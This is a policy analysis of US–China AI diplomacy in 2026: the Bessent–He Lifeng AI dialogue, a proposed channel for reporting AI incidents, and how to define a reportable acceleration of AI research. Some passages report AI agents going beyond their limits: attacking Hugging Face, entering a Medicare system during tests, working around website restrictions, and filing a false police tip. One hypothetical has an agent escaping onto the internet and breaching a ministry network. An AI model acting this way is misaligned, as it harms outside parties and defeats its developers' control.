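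The aftermath of the two earlier statements is a fair guide to what the Lima sentence might achieve. Two years after Reagan and Gorbachev issued theirs, they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases. Less than two months after the 2022 statement, Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert. The wording was nearly identical both times, but in the 1980s the two governments had negotiators working on missiles before and after the summit, and in 2022 the five powers had nothing comparable. A shared sentence seems to help governments that are already negotiating but to do very little otherwise.

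### What a warning could take from Lima

The Lima agreement came with no phone line, staff or schedule of meetings. If, on the morning after the meeting, American officials had reached the judgment in the specimen warning, the agreement would have given them nobody to call.

The summit would have been an excellent place to deliver the warning. Xi was there with Wang Yi and Cai Qi, his chief of staff, so China's leaders would have heard the warning as soon as it was interpreted. But Biden and Xi met in person only three times in four years, so the chance of a meeting falling within a given 72-hour period was tiny.

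Lima is more useful as a precedent for wording. The sentence is short, binds both countries equally, and requires neither to reveal anything. The specimen warning describes an advance in only one country and reveals information that its rival would very much want. It also uses the phrase "moderate confidence", which the two governments have yet to translate together. Negotiators needed more than a year to agree on thirteen words about something neither country was planning to do. The two governments could not settle the terms of an acceleration warning in three days, so they would have to agree on its vocabulary long before either needed it.

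The other lesson is that leaders would find it much harder to endorse a similar sentence affirming the need to tell each other promptly if AI began to speed up AI research sharply. The Lima sentence requires each government to refrain from something, whereas this one would require a government to act at a moment that only it could detect, and to give up a secret. The country that expected to accelerate first would be promising more than its rival. Either could break the promise by staying silent, and the other might never find out.

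A principle closer to the Lima statement would have a better chance. The presidents might, for example, affirm the need to maintain human control over the development of more advanced AI. Xi and Wang already use nearly the same words about AI in general, and people still set research priorities at leading American companies. The principle would not oblige anyone to send a warning, but an American official could present the specimen warning as relevant to something both presidents had endorsed, and the Chinese official who received it could pass it upward on the same basis.

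Citing the Lima sentence in the warning could backfire. It is the only specific limit on AI that both governments have published, so a hurried drafter might well open the warning with it to show goodwill. Some Chinese readers, seeing a message about AI research begin with nuclear weapons, would conclude that the acceleration was happening in a weapons program.

The Shenzhen meeting also shows what could happen to a warning that one president gave the other only in conversation. If Trump had described the laboratory's fourfold speed-up to Xi on November 19, Bessent might have announced on television the next day that Beijing now knew, while Xinhua's account might still have contained only the line about keeping AI under human control. People outside the room would have had no text to work from, including the Chinese specialists who would have to look for the same speed-up in their own laboratories.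 A written message, or a sentence that both governments agreed to publish, would avoid this. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least publish such a sentence about the understanding on military AI.

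## The AI dialogue agreed by Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi revived official talks on AI in 2026 and assigned them to their trade negotiators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the US side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic talks with Washington, leads the Chinese side. The two teams held a first session in September, days before the presidents formally agreed on the dialogue. The governments promised another exchange for November, but there is no public record that it took place.

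### From Beijing to the first session

The presidents discussed AI in Beijing during Trump's visit of May 13–15. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said afterwards that they had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

Bessent described a narrower plan, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals, terrorists and other groups outside any government, Malay Mail (2026) reported. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, expected a broader agenda than in 2024 and suggested that the two sides might compare notes on youth employment.

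In July, Reuters reported that talks would take place in September, with Bessent leading the American team. Its five sources said the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided, according to Quartz (2026). Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington.

Bessent and He Lifeng met on Sunday, September 20, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism and said it would stay in close contact with Washington on follow-up work through that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The wording was careful, because Beijing had already called the 2024 Geneva meeting the first of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China held those earlier talks under a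 different ministry.

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the session on CNBC the next day. He said the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue and a hotline for AI safety incidents. He hoped they would next discuss protocols, so that both governments had the same understanding of the main risks. He gave rogue agents and non-state actors as examples of these risks, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He mentioned the pace of AI research only when discussing American companies. He blamed OpenAI's managers for an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

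### Two texts and two names

Xi told Trump at the White House on September 24 that their countries should play to their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and that they could continue the dialogue. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) reports that Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and the two countries should keep talking about it. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

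The White House posted a fact sheet late the next evening, and Beijing published its own list of outcomes on September 26. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both documents.

| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
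| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

The two governments' passages match almost clause for clause, unlike the Geneva readouts. This is progress after two years of rival summaries. Officials very probably worked from a common draft, and each government then changed the few words it cared about.

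An October meeting would have fit "by November" but not "in November". A meeting during the Shenzhen summit would have fit Beijing's text and, on an ordinary reading, Washington's. Neither passage specifies a date for later exchanges or who will attend.

The White House said the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Berkowitz reported for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's list calls it AI throughout, so if Xi agreed to the term, his government did not adopt it. On September 29 Trump signed an order telling the US government to use "super intelligence" and to stop recognizing the term "artificial intelligence". He said "artificial" suggests something fake, while this technology is real, according to CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

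The new name does not change the forum's scope, and Washington uses "superintelligence" for AI of any ability. But researchers have long used the word for AI far beyond human ability, and Chinese uses the same four characters, 超级智能, for both meanings. In September Xinhua translated Trump's words with the ordinary Chinese term for AI, but in its Chinese report on the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi speaks of AI and Trump of 超级智能. A Chinese reader who has not followed the American renaming could reasonably think the two men were discussing different technologies.

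### The exchange promised for November

Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. On November 10 he told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. A week later the talks were still pending, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour, with He Lifeng and Wang Yi present. According to Xinhua, Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" they had announced in May. Xinhua's report does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, and neither does AsiaOne's account of Bessent listing the trip's achievements for CNBC. On November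 24, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month.

Coverage of the summit and the days after it includes no date, participant list or readout for a November exchange. Bessent and He Lifeng were both in Shenzhen and could still have talked privately, or the governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange.

A substantial session on AI is less likely to have taken place because officials would probably have announced it, as they did a video call about tariffs. The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up in 2026 to negotiate tariff cuts, first met by video on November 13. The Commerce Ministry publicized the meeting within a week and said that a working group on agriculture would follow, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If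 there was no substantial AI session, the new dialogue is in the same position as the Geneva forum in the summer of 2024, with one session held and a second promised.

### A forum inside the trade talks

Americans who took part in the Geneva talks complained that Beijing had sent diplomats rather than AI specialists. In 2026 China gave the lead to He Lifeng, whose officials are trade negotiators who also don't specialize in AI.

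The change gave the dialogue more direct access to the presidents. Yang Tao, who led for China in Geneva, headed one department of the foreign ministry. He Lifeng is a vice-premier who sat with Xi in both Washington and Shenzhen, and Bessent is a cabinet secretary who travels with Trump. A message between He Lifeng and Bessent would pass through only one person on each side to reach the presidents.

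They also talk often. Besides the formal rounds, He Lifeng spoke to Bessent by video in July. The presidents expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in Miami, but the video calls matter more than the summits for sending an urgent message.

The dialogue still lacks technical knowledge. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. Bessent and He Lifeng bring the access and much of the economic knowledge, but no one who tests models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between technical experts in the main agencies of both countries, and warns against turning the exchange into a negotiation over concessions, which is what trade talks are.

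They are also fragile. A truce, under which each government has suspended some tariffs and export restrictions, was due to expire on November 10, but the Washington summit extended it to January 10, 2027. The two sides have not finished a plan to cut tariffs on some $30 billion of goods from each country. If the truce collapses, the people who are supposed to discuss AI would also be fighting over tariffs.

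On the other hand, the Geneva forum lapsed partly because neither government needed it, whereas both need to talk about tariffs, and a quarrel tends to make those talks more frequent. Contact between Bessent and He Lifeng will therefore probably continue through periods of tension, though AI may not stay on their agenda. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to start with something easy, such as farm trade, rather than AI and chip controls. Events so far fit his view: the Board of Trade met in November and arranged its next step, while the AI dialogue left no record.

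The arrangement also depends heavily on a few individuals. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The channel could therefore close when Trump, Xi or Bessent leaves office.

### Reasons for distrust

On September 8, twelve days before the first AI session, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The dispute matters for an acceleration warning because the specimen warning invites technical questions, and American officials who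 think Chinese laboratories advance by copying would take such questions from Beijing as requests for more to copy.

The two governments have argued over chips for longer. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under license. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. On November 24, Caixin reported that Washington had blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies, including one linked to Alibaba.

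China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published four days before the new restrictions, criticized the United States for urging cooperation on AI while limiting technology exports to China, calling this a contradiction between words and deeds. Beijing sees the controls as containment, and each new one makes it harder for Beijing to trust an American offer to share information about AI.

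The two sides also give incompatible explanations for the talks. Bessent has argued that China is willing to talk about AI because the United States is ahead. In July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, joined Chinese AI partnerships. An American warning of acceleration would fit Bessent's account. Chinese readers who believed their own commentators would wonder why a government that had asked for talks because it was losing now said that it was pulling away, and some would conclude that it was bluffing.

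Washington has also limited the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI rules, so his remarks were partly a reply to Beijing. They leave room for a warning of AI acceleration, because a warning creates no rules. But an American official who proposed standing procedures for such warnings might have to show colleagues that these procedures were not the start of a governance scheme.

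### Why they talk anyway

Bessent says the dialogue is meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between ...". Of the reasons either government has given, preventing a misunderstanding comes closest to the case for an acceleration warning. His more immediate concern is cyberattacks, in which he says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and Washington can do little about models released in China without talking to Beijing.

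China's reasons for dialogue lean toward development. Two days after the outcomes appeared, the Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported Beijing's view. Xi also wants the two countries to prevent misuse of the technology together. The China Daily editorial that complained about export controls still argued for more dialogue, on the grounds that competition should have limits and the two countries could keep their differences under control. China also gains standing from being treated as one of two AI powers, and Xi used that standing in Shenzhen, where he was hosting the region's leaders.

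Both governments would like to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from third parties such as hackers and terrorists, and neither loses anything to the other by saying so. A sharp acceleration of AI progress inside an American company is a different subject, because the party most affected would be China, the other participant in the dialogue.

### The specimen warning in December 2026

Suppose American officials reach the judgment in the specimen warning on Saturday, December 5, 2026. They have until Tuesday to get it to China's leaders, and the Miami summit is about a week away. Bessent could ask for a video call with He Lifeng on Sunday, and He Lifeng could report to Xi the same day. Of the forums discussed so far, this dialogue is the first that could plausibly meet the deadline through its normal working contacts.

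Trump's order would cause trouble from the first sentence of the warning. If AI systems at one American laboratory had done a year's research in three months, the drafters would have to call them "SI systems", and a literal Chinese translation would use the characters for superintelligence. He Lifeng's own staff know what Washington means by the term, but a specialist elsewhere in Beijing who received the text on Monday might think the laboratory had built a machine more capable than any human being, which the warning does not claim. The September texts suggest that each government could avoid this by keeping its own word in its own version, provided that officials had agreed beforehand that the two words mean the same thing.

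He Lifeng would then need someone to judge the claim. He once ran the state planning commission, which sent someone to Geneva, so he would know which ministries to call. But the dialogue has no publicly known technical staff. The warning includes a request for China to name an official who can ask questions, and He might well name a trade official. Neither Bessent nor his usual negotiators could answer a serious question about how much of the speed-up came from extra chips, so the first useful conversation would have to wait until both governments had found specialists.

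The message would also come from the man negotiating the trade truce's renewal, five weeks before the truce runs out. In the first section's invented example, Chinese analysts put the chance of a real acceleration at 20% and expect Washington to send a warning 60% of the time if it is real. Suppose they also think Washington would send a false warning 10% of the time in a quiet month and 25% shortly before a trade deadline. The same warning would then raise their estimate to 60% in a quiet month but only to about 38% in December.

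Negotiators on both sides would be tempted to treat the warning as an opening bid. He Lifeng might ask what Washington wanted in return for the information, or reply that a country worried about a dangerous gap should relax its chip controls. Bessent would have a good answer to the first point, because Washington asks only for a receipt and a name in the specimen warning, but he would find the second harder to answer.

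A warning from China to the United States would probably be less effective than one from the United States to China. If He Lifeng told Bessent that a Chinese laboratory had sped up its research fourfold, Bessent would first ask about smuggled chips and stolen model outputs. They might not discuss the laboratory's methods for days.

In Miami, Trump and Xi will have to settle the truce and the unfinished tariff cuts. They could also agree that each government will name one technical official to the dialogue and publish both names. This would require no trade concessions from either side, and Bessent and He Lifeng would know whom to bring into the call.

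## The channel for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a line on which each government could tell the other about AI incidents. Each government's published summary of the summit has one sentence about the line, and neither government had announced by early December that it was working. Most public information about the line comes from Bessent, who proposed it and has described it differently on different occasions.

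### How the proposal became a sentence

Bessent told reporters that at talks in Manhattan on September 20 he had proposed to He Lifeng a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). He presented it as a way to communicate, not as a treaty (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the talks did not cover controls on chip exports, so Beijing could not trade its agreement for chips. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, confirmed that AI had come up and called the talks "not bad". By the next day, Beijing had not said publicly whether it accepted the proposal.

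By the end of the week, both governments had published the sentence agreeing to establish the channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the channel separately from the dialogue, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes one mechanism for incidents and for discussing risks and benefits. If Xinhua is right, officials could keep the channel open while the dialogue was suspended. Wu also reports that the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Neither government has explained which arrangement would apply if a military AI system went wrong.

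A week after the summit, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). It is odd that he still planned to propose something the presidents had already accepted. Perhaps they had agreed only to have a channel, and the Treasury was still working out how it would operate.

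Bessent returned to the subject on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. In the text the Treasury released, he said the two sides expected to establish a direct channel so that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Reuters reported him as saying that they had already agreed to establish it. On either account the channel did not yet exist, and he gave no start date or details of how officials would handle an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) pointed out. Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reported his remarks about the dialogue but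 left out the channel.

The descriptions cover different events.

| Date in 2026 | Who described the channel | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| September 20 | Bessent, after proposing it | AI incidents that could affect national security |
| September 25–26 | Both governments | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents" |
| October 3 | Bessent, to Axios | Something going wrong with AI |
| November 10 | Bessent, in his speech | Serious incidents involving the sender's own models |

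Beijing has agreed only to the September sentence, which sets no threshold. Bessent's November wording is the most precise, but it leaves out anything that one government notices about the other's models. He had given Axios an example of this, in which Kimi, a Chinese AI model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. He thought the incident had helped persuade Beijing that the technology was powerful. Because the model was Chinese, only China would have had something to report under the November wording, even though it might have been the last to learn of the incident.

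The November wording also fits badly with his main worry about China, that anyone can download its open models and run them without guardrails. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack a hospital, the Chinese government might know nothing about it.

### What the two governments have left open

A week after the speech, EconoTimes found that no public document explained who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report, or what either should do after an alert. The documents also set no deadline beyond Bessent's "promptly" and do not list the evidence an alert should include. Researchers have published answers to several of these questions, some before the governments agreed on anything.

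Deciding what to report is the hardest part. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado argue that a threshold should pick out incidents that countries need to contain or respond to together. They add that its designers have to know what data each party will have at each stage of an incident. This matters for the US–China channel because a company usually sees an incident first, and officials will not call their counterparts if the rule for doing so depends on facts known only to the company.

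*Incident reporting*, a proposed template for the two governments, includes a trigger that officials could measure, the disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. An official at a power company could apply it without knowing anything about AI. But the trigger would miss an agent that quietly copied files for a month without disrupting anything.

The same template would send reports through existing secure points of contact in each country. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues against this because the existing lines lack people who could judge how significant an AI incident was and avoid misreading it. Both views could be accommodated if the duty officers who already answer the secure lines took the reports and each government named a specialist they could call at any hour.

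The template allows reports up to 48 hours after the incident. Logogram calls for procedures faster than diplomatic cables and ordinary hotlines, and notes that the defense ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Two days would be far too long if an agent were spreading through computer networks, but it would be adequate for the specimen warning, which has a 72-hour limit of its own.

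A report based on the template would be short, containing a model card (a developer's standard description of a model), the nature of the failure, whether the developer had contained it, a summary of the impact, and the follow-up. An engineer who received the report could act on it, and a developer could fill it in without revealing its training methods.

Nobody has worked out the receiver's part in as much detail as the sender's. At a minimum, the receiver would confirm that the message had arrived, check its own systems for the same fault, and hold off on retaliation while the sender investigated. Holding off on retaliation is the most valuable of these steps and the hardest to promise in advance.

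Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which US and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. They think the two governments can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. Regular meetings would also let officials review the last alert and argue about whether it should have been sent, which they could hardly do on an emergency line.

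Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a simpler idea in June 2024, shortly after the Geneva talks. The governments could create an AI hotline for both civilian and military systems, or explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines. The second option needs no new equipment or staff. It would also have settled the question about military AI that the September agreements leave open, but would not have answered Logogram's objection about expertise.

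### How an accident could look like an attack

Christopher LaRoche's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is the best-known criticism of the channel. According to EconoTimes's summary, he cites the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of what such a line can do, but argues that the United States and China have not agreed on which incidents to report to each other or how to respond to a report. Until they do, one government could misread a technical event as an attack.

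An AI agent being tested by an American company could find a way onto the internet and break into a Chinese ministry's network. The Chinese defenders would see a patient, competent intruder working from an American data center. The logs might look the same if an American intelligence agency were responsible, and intelligence agencies do break into ministries. If Washington called promptly, the defenders would have another explanation to test, and they could ask the company for details that an intelligence agency would struggle to fake.

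LaRoche's point about shared criteria matters even more if nobody calls. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Chinese defenders put the chance of an accident at 10%. They expect Washington to report 80% of its accidents and never to pass off a deliberate attack as one. If two days go by without a call, they should cut their estimate to about 2%. Without a channel, it would have stayed at 10%. But the American officials may have decided not to call because they thought the break-in too minor to report. A channel can therefore be worse than none if the two sides have different thresholds for reporting.

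One remedy is a low threshold, so that officials report almost every incident that involves the other country's systems. Washington and Beijing would both dislike this, since every report would be an admission of failure and some would reveal what a model can do. *Incident reporting* recommends a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system because of the mistrust between the two countries. Voluntary reporting would make silence less dangerous, since the receiver would no longer expect a report of every incident, but it would also make the channel less informative.

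### Two accidents at American companies

OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Under the September 20 proposal, Washington would probably not have told Beijing, because nothing in the case threatened national security. The sentence agreed at the summit has no threshold, so read literally, it could cover the case. Under the November wording, the answer depends on whether the incident was "serious", which is undefined. The infrastructure trigger in *Incident reporting* would not apply, since the model did not take the service down. Gomez and Machado's test favors notifying Canberra, where officials could act on the intrusion, rather than Beijing.

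Anthropic's case involved more sites, and some belonged to the American government. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the company reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip went to spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

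An alert to Beijing about this would have been hard to justify in Washington, because American officials would have been telling a rival how software got around restrictions on their own agencies' websites. Anthropic published an account anyway, so Beijing could read about it in October. The Philadelphia police were more concerned about the two months it took to detect and report the false tip, which they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. A 48-hour deadline that started with the incident would have expired weeks before anybody knew about it, so the deadline would have to start when a company or a government finds out.

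Neither case would have led to a call to Beijing under any of the likely readings, and neither needed to on its own. Together, though, they show that within one summer, models from two leading American companies did things on outside systems that their developers had not intended, and OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face. Chinese officials have a direct interest in this pattern because the next system affected could be one of theirs. Gomez and Machado say that a definition of an incident should include patterns of incidents, and such a definition would include this one. A single company might not see the pattern, so someone in government would have to track cases across companies.

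Of the things the published designs cover, a pattern is also the closest to an acceleration, because it describes a trend and does not depend on one disaster.

### Why an acceleration is not an incident

In ordinary use, an incident is an event, usually unwelcome, that happens at a particular time. The specimen warning describes a change in speed over many months, which the laboratory is pleased with. It also includes the sentence "They know of no accident or loss of control", which its drafters would have put in to reassure Beijing. A duty officer on an incident line who read that sentence could reasonably decide that the message had been sent to the wrong channel.

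The standard report does not fit a warning of acceleration either. *Incident reporting* calls for the nature of the failure and its containment status, but nothing has failed, and there is nothing to contain unless the laboratory is willing to call its own success a hazard. The model card would probably be missing as well, since the systems doing the research might be unreleased. The same difficulty affects the other exchange that Bessent described in November, on testing advanced models before their release, because a laboratory can use a model to speed up its own research for months without releasing it.

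American officials would also have a political reason not to classify an acceleration as something going wrong. "We want safe acceleration," Bessent told Axios in October. He was talking about AI development in general, and he has also told worried laboratories to slow down. But a Treasury that treats speed as the goal is unlikely to list an acceleration among the events to report to China.

The governments could bring acceleration within the channel's scope by defining it as a reportable event. A threshold on the share of research done by AI would be the easiest to write, but it would be a poor one because it would measure automation rather than the speed of research. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in hours worked. A rule that required notice at that point would have produced an alert, even though the company could not say how much faster its research was going.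 Beijing would soon learn to ignore alerts that didn't show whether research had sped up.

A threshold on speed comes closer to what the warning is about. The following clause is invented.

> "Incident" includes a judgment by either government that AI systems have at least halved the time a laboratory in its country needs to complete a program of AI research, after allowing for added computing power. That government will notify the other within 72 hours of the judgment, even if no harm has occurred.

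The laboratory in the example cut a program from twelve months to three. If new chips alone would have cut it to six months, AI accounts for the drop from six to three, which just meets the threshold. If chips alone would have cut it to four months, AI saved only one month of the four, and the government would have nothing to report. Whether the threshold is met therefore depends on an estimate of how long the program would have taken without AI, which only the laboratory's own staff could make with any confidence.

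The clause also has a loophole. The 72 hours begin with a formal judgment, so officials who preferred to keep quiet could leave the assessment in draft. Starting the clock at the laboratory's first report to the government would close that loophole, but the laboratory might then delay reporting. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, raised a related objection to treating AI as a matter for arms control. He told a Brookings audience in October that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A numerical threshold on research speed would need that kind of data.

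### Starting narrow

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested at the same event that the two governments begin with "selective sharing". They could exchange limited information about incidents of concern, including information that was already public, then expand the arrangement gradually and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. Elsewhere he has talked of exchanging technical information that isn't sensitive, and has warned that distrust could slow even that. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases would suit this approach well because officials could use the published accounts to compare whether each side would have wanted a call, without revealing secrets.

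Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also argued for modest expectations. He thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side, for example exchanges on testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. He hoped the November meeting would produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan considered both feasible. In July, Brookings had already advised limiting the official talks to shared technical risks, namely cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and AI reliability failures.

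A narrow channel is easier to agree on and would give each government practice in sending and checking messages. Accurate reports of small incidents would also give the receiver some reason to believe later reports. For example, honest reports about websites might persuade Chinese analysts that Washington bluffs less often than they had thought, and they would then give more weight to a warning of acceleration. The effect would be limited, because a government might gain far more by lying about a fourfold speed-up than by lying about a police tip line.

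The objection to starting narrow is that the channel would carry no warning when one mattered most. An acceleration crosses no border, causes no damage, and can be proven only with sensitive evidence. For all three reasons, it falls outside what Chan and Sheehan propose to share first. Officials who had spent two years exchanging notes on published accidents would have no authority to share anything else, and when they needed it they would have to ask superiors who had never considered the question. Silence might also falsely reassure leaders. If Beijing knew that Washington reported AI incidents, and had heard nothing, some officials would conclude that nothing important was happening in American laboratories.

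These objections are serious, but they count against a closed list of topics more than against beginning with small cases. The two governments could keep Chan's starting point and add one sentence saying that either may use the channel for any urgent message about AI, and that the receiver will pass it to a named senior official within a day. This would not oblige anyone to report an acceleration, so silence would still not prove that there was none. But neither side would have to define an acceleration, disclose data, or promise more than the other. The officer who received the specimen warning would have an instruction to send it upward, whatever it said about accidents.

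## How earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing performed

The incident channel would be at least the fourth hotline between the two governments. They agreed on one for their presidents in 1998, one for their defense chiefs in 2008 and one for cybercrime in 2015. In several crises, American officials have called Beijing and nobody senior would talk to them. This record is the best evidence of how a new line might perform in a crisis, although most of it comes from American accounts.

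### Who answers

The first hotline between Washington and Beijing was the presidential link, which Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced in April 1998. Talks on it had begun after a military confrontation in the Taiwan Strait in 1996. Bill Clinton said the link would make it "easier to confer at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022). Neither this link nor any of the later ones is a red phone on a leader's desk, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023).

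The defense telephone link took longer to set up. The Pentagon proposed it in the early 2000s, George W. Bush raised it with Hu Jintao in September 2007, and the Pentagon announced the agreement on February 29, 2008, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated his counterpart, Liang Guanglie, on a promotion, according to Baker's *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

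To use the link, one ministry sends the other a request, and staff on both sides arrange an encrypted call between senior officials. The two militaries later agreed on detailed but voluntary rules, which the USC U.S.-China Institute has published. The caller should give 48 hours' notice and propose the call in writing, with the names of both speakers, the reason for the call and two possible times. The other ministry should reply in writing within 24 hours. The 48 hours' notice that Logogram complained about applies only to routine calls. In a crisis the caller can skip it, and either ministry can offer a different official if the first choice is unavailable.

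The cyber hotline came out of a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. It connects officials who handle cybercrime and network security, and it was meant to resolve problems with requests for help in investigations. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) dates its start to 2016. The two governments agreed in October 2017 to keep it for urgent cases, but there is no public record of either using it in an emergency. Investigators may have called each other without making it public, or the line may have fallen out of use along with the talks that produced it. Of the earlier hotlines, the cyber hotline is the most similar to the AI incident channel, so its record would have been the most useful.

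### When Washington called

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan Island with 24 Americans aboard. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador in Beijing, called the foreign ministry, which took 12 hours to answer, according to Freeman and McFarland. Pacific Forum puts the delay at 24 hours and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned". The presidential hotline, set up three years earlier, played no part. China held the crew for eleven days.

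Beijing went further in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on August 2 and 3. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. On August 5 Beijing canceled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on crime and climate. The canceled meetings included the annual policy talks, where the telephone link's rules say the two militaries are supposed to review every call that either had proposed.

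The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* reports that the policy talks resumed in January 2024, two months after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The talks had been suspended for 17 months. The two defense ministers spoke again that April, according to *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024).

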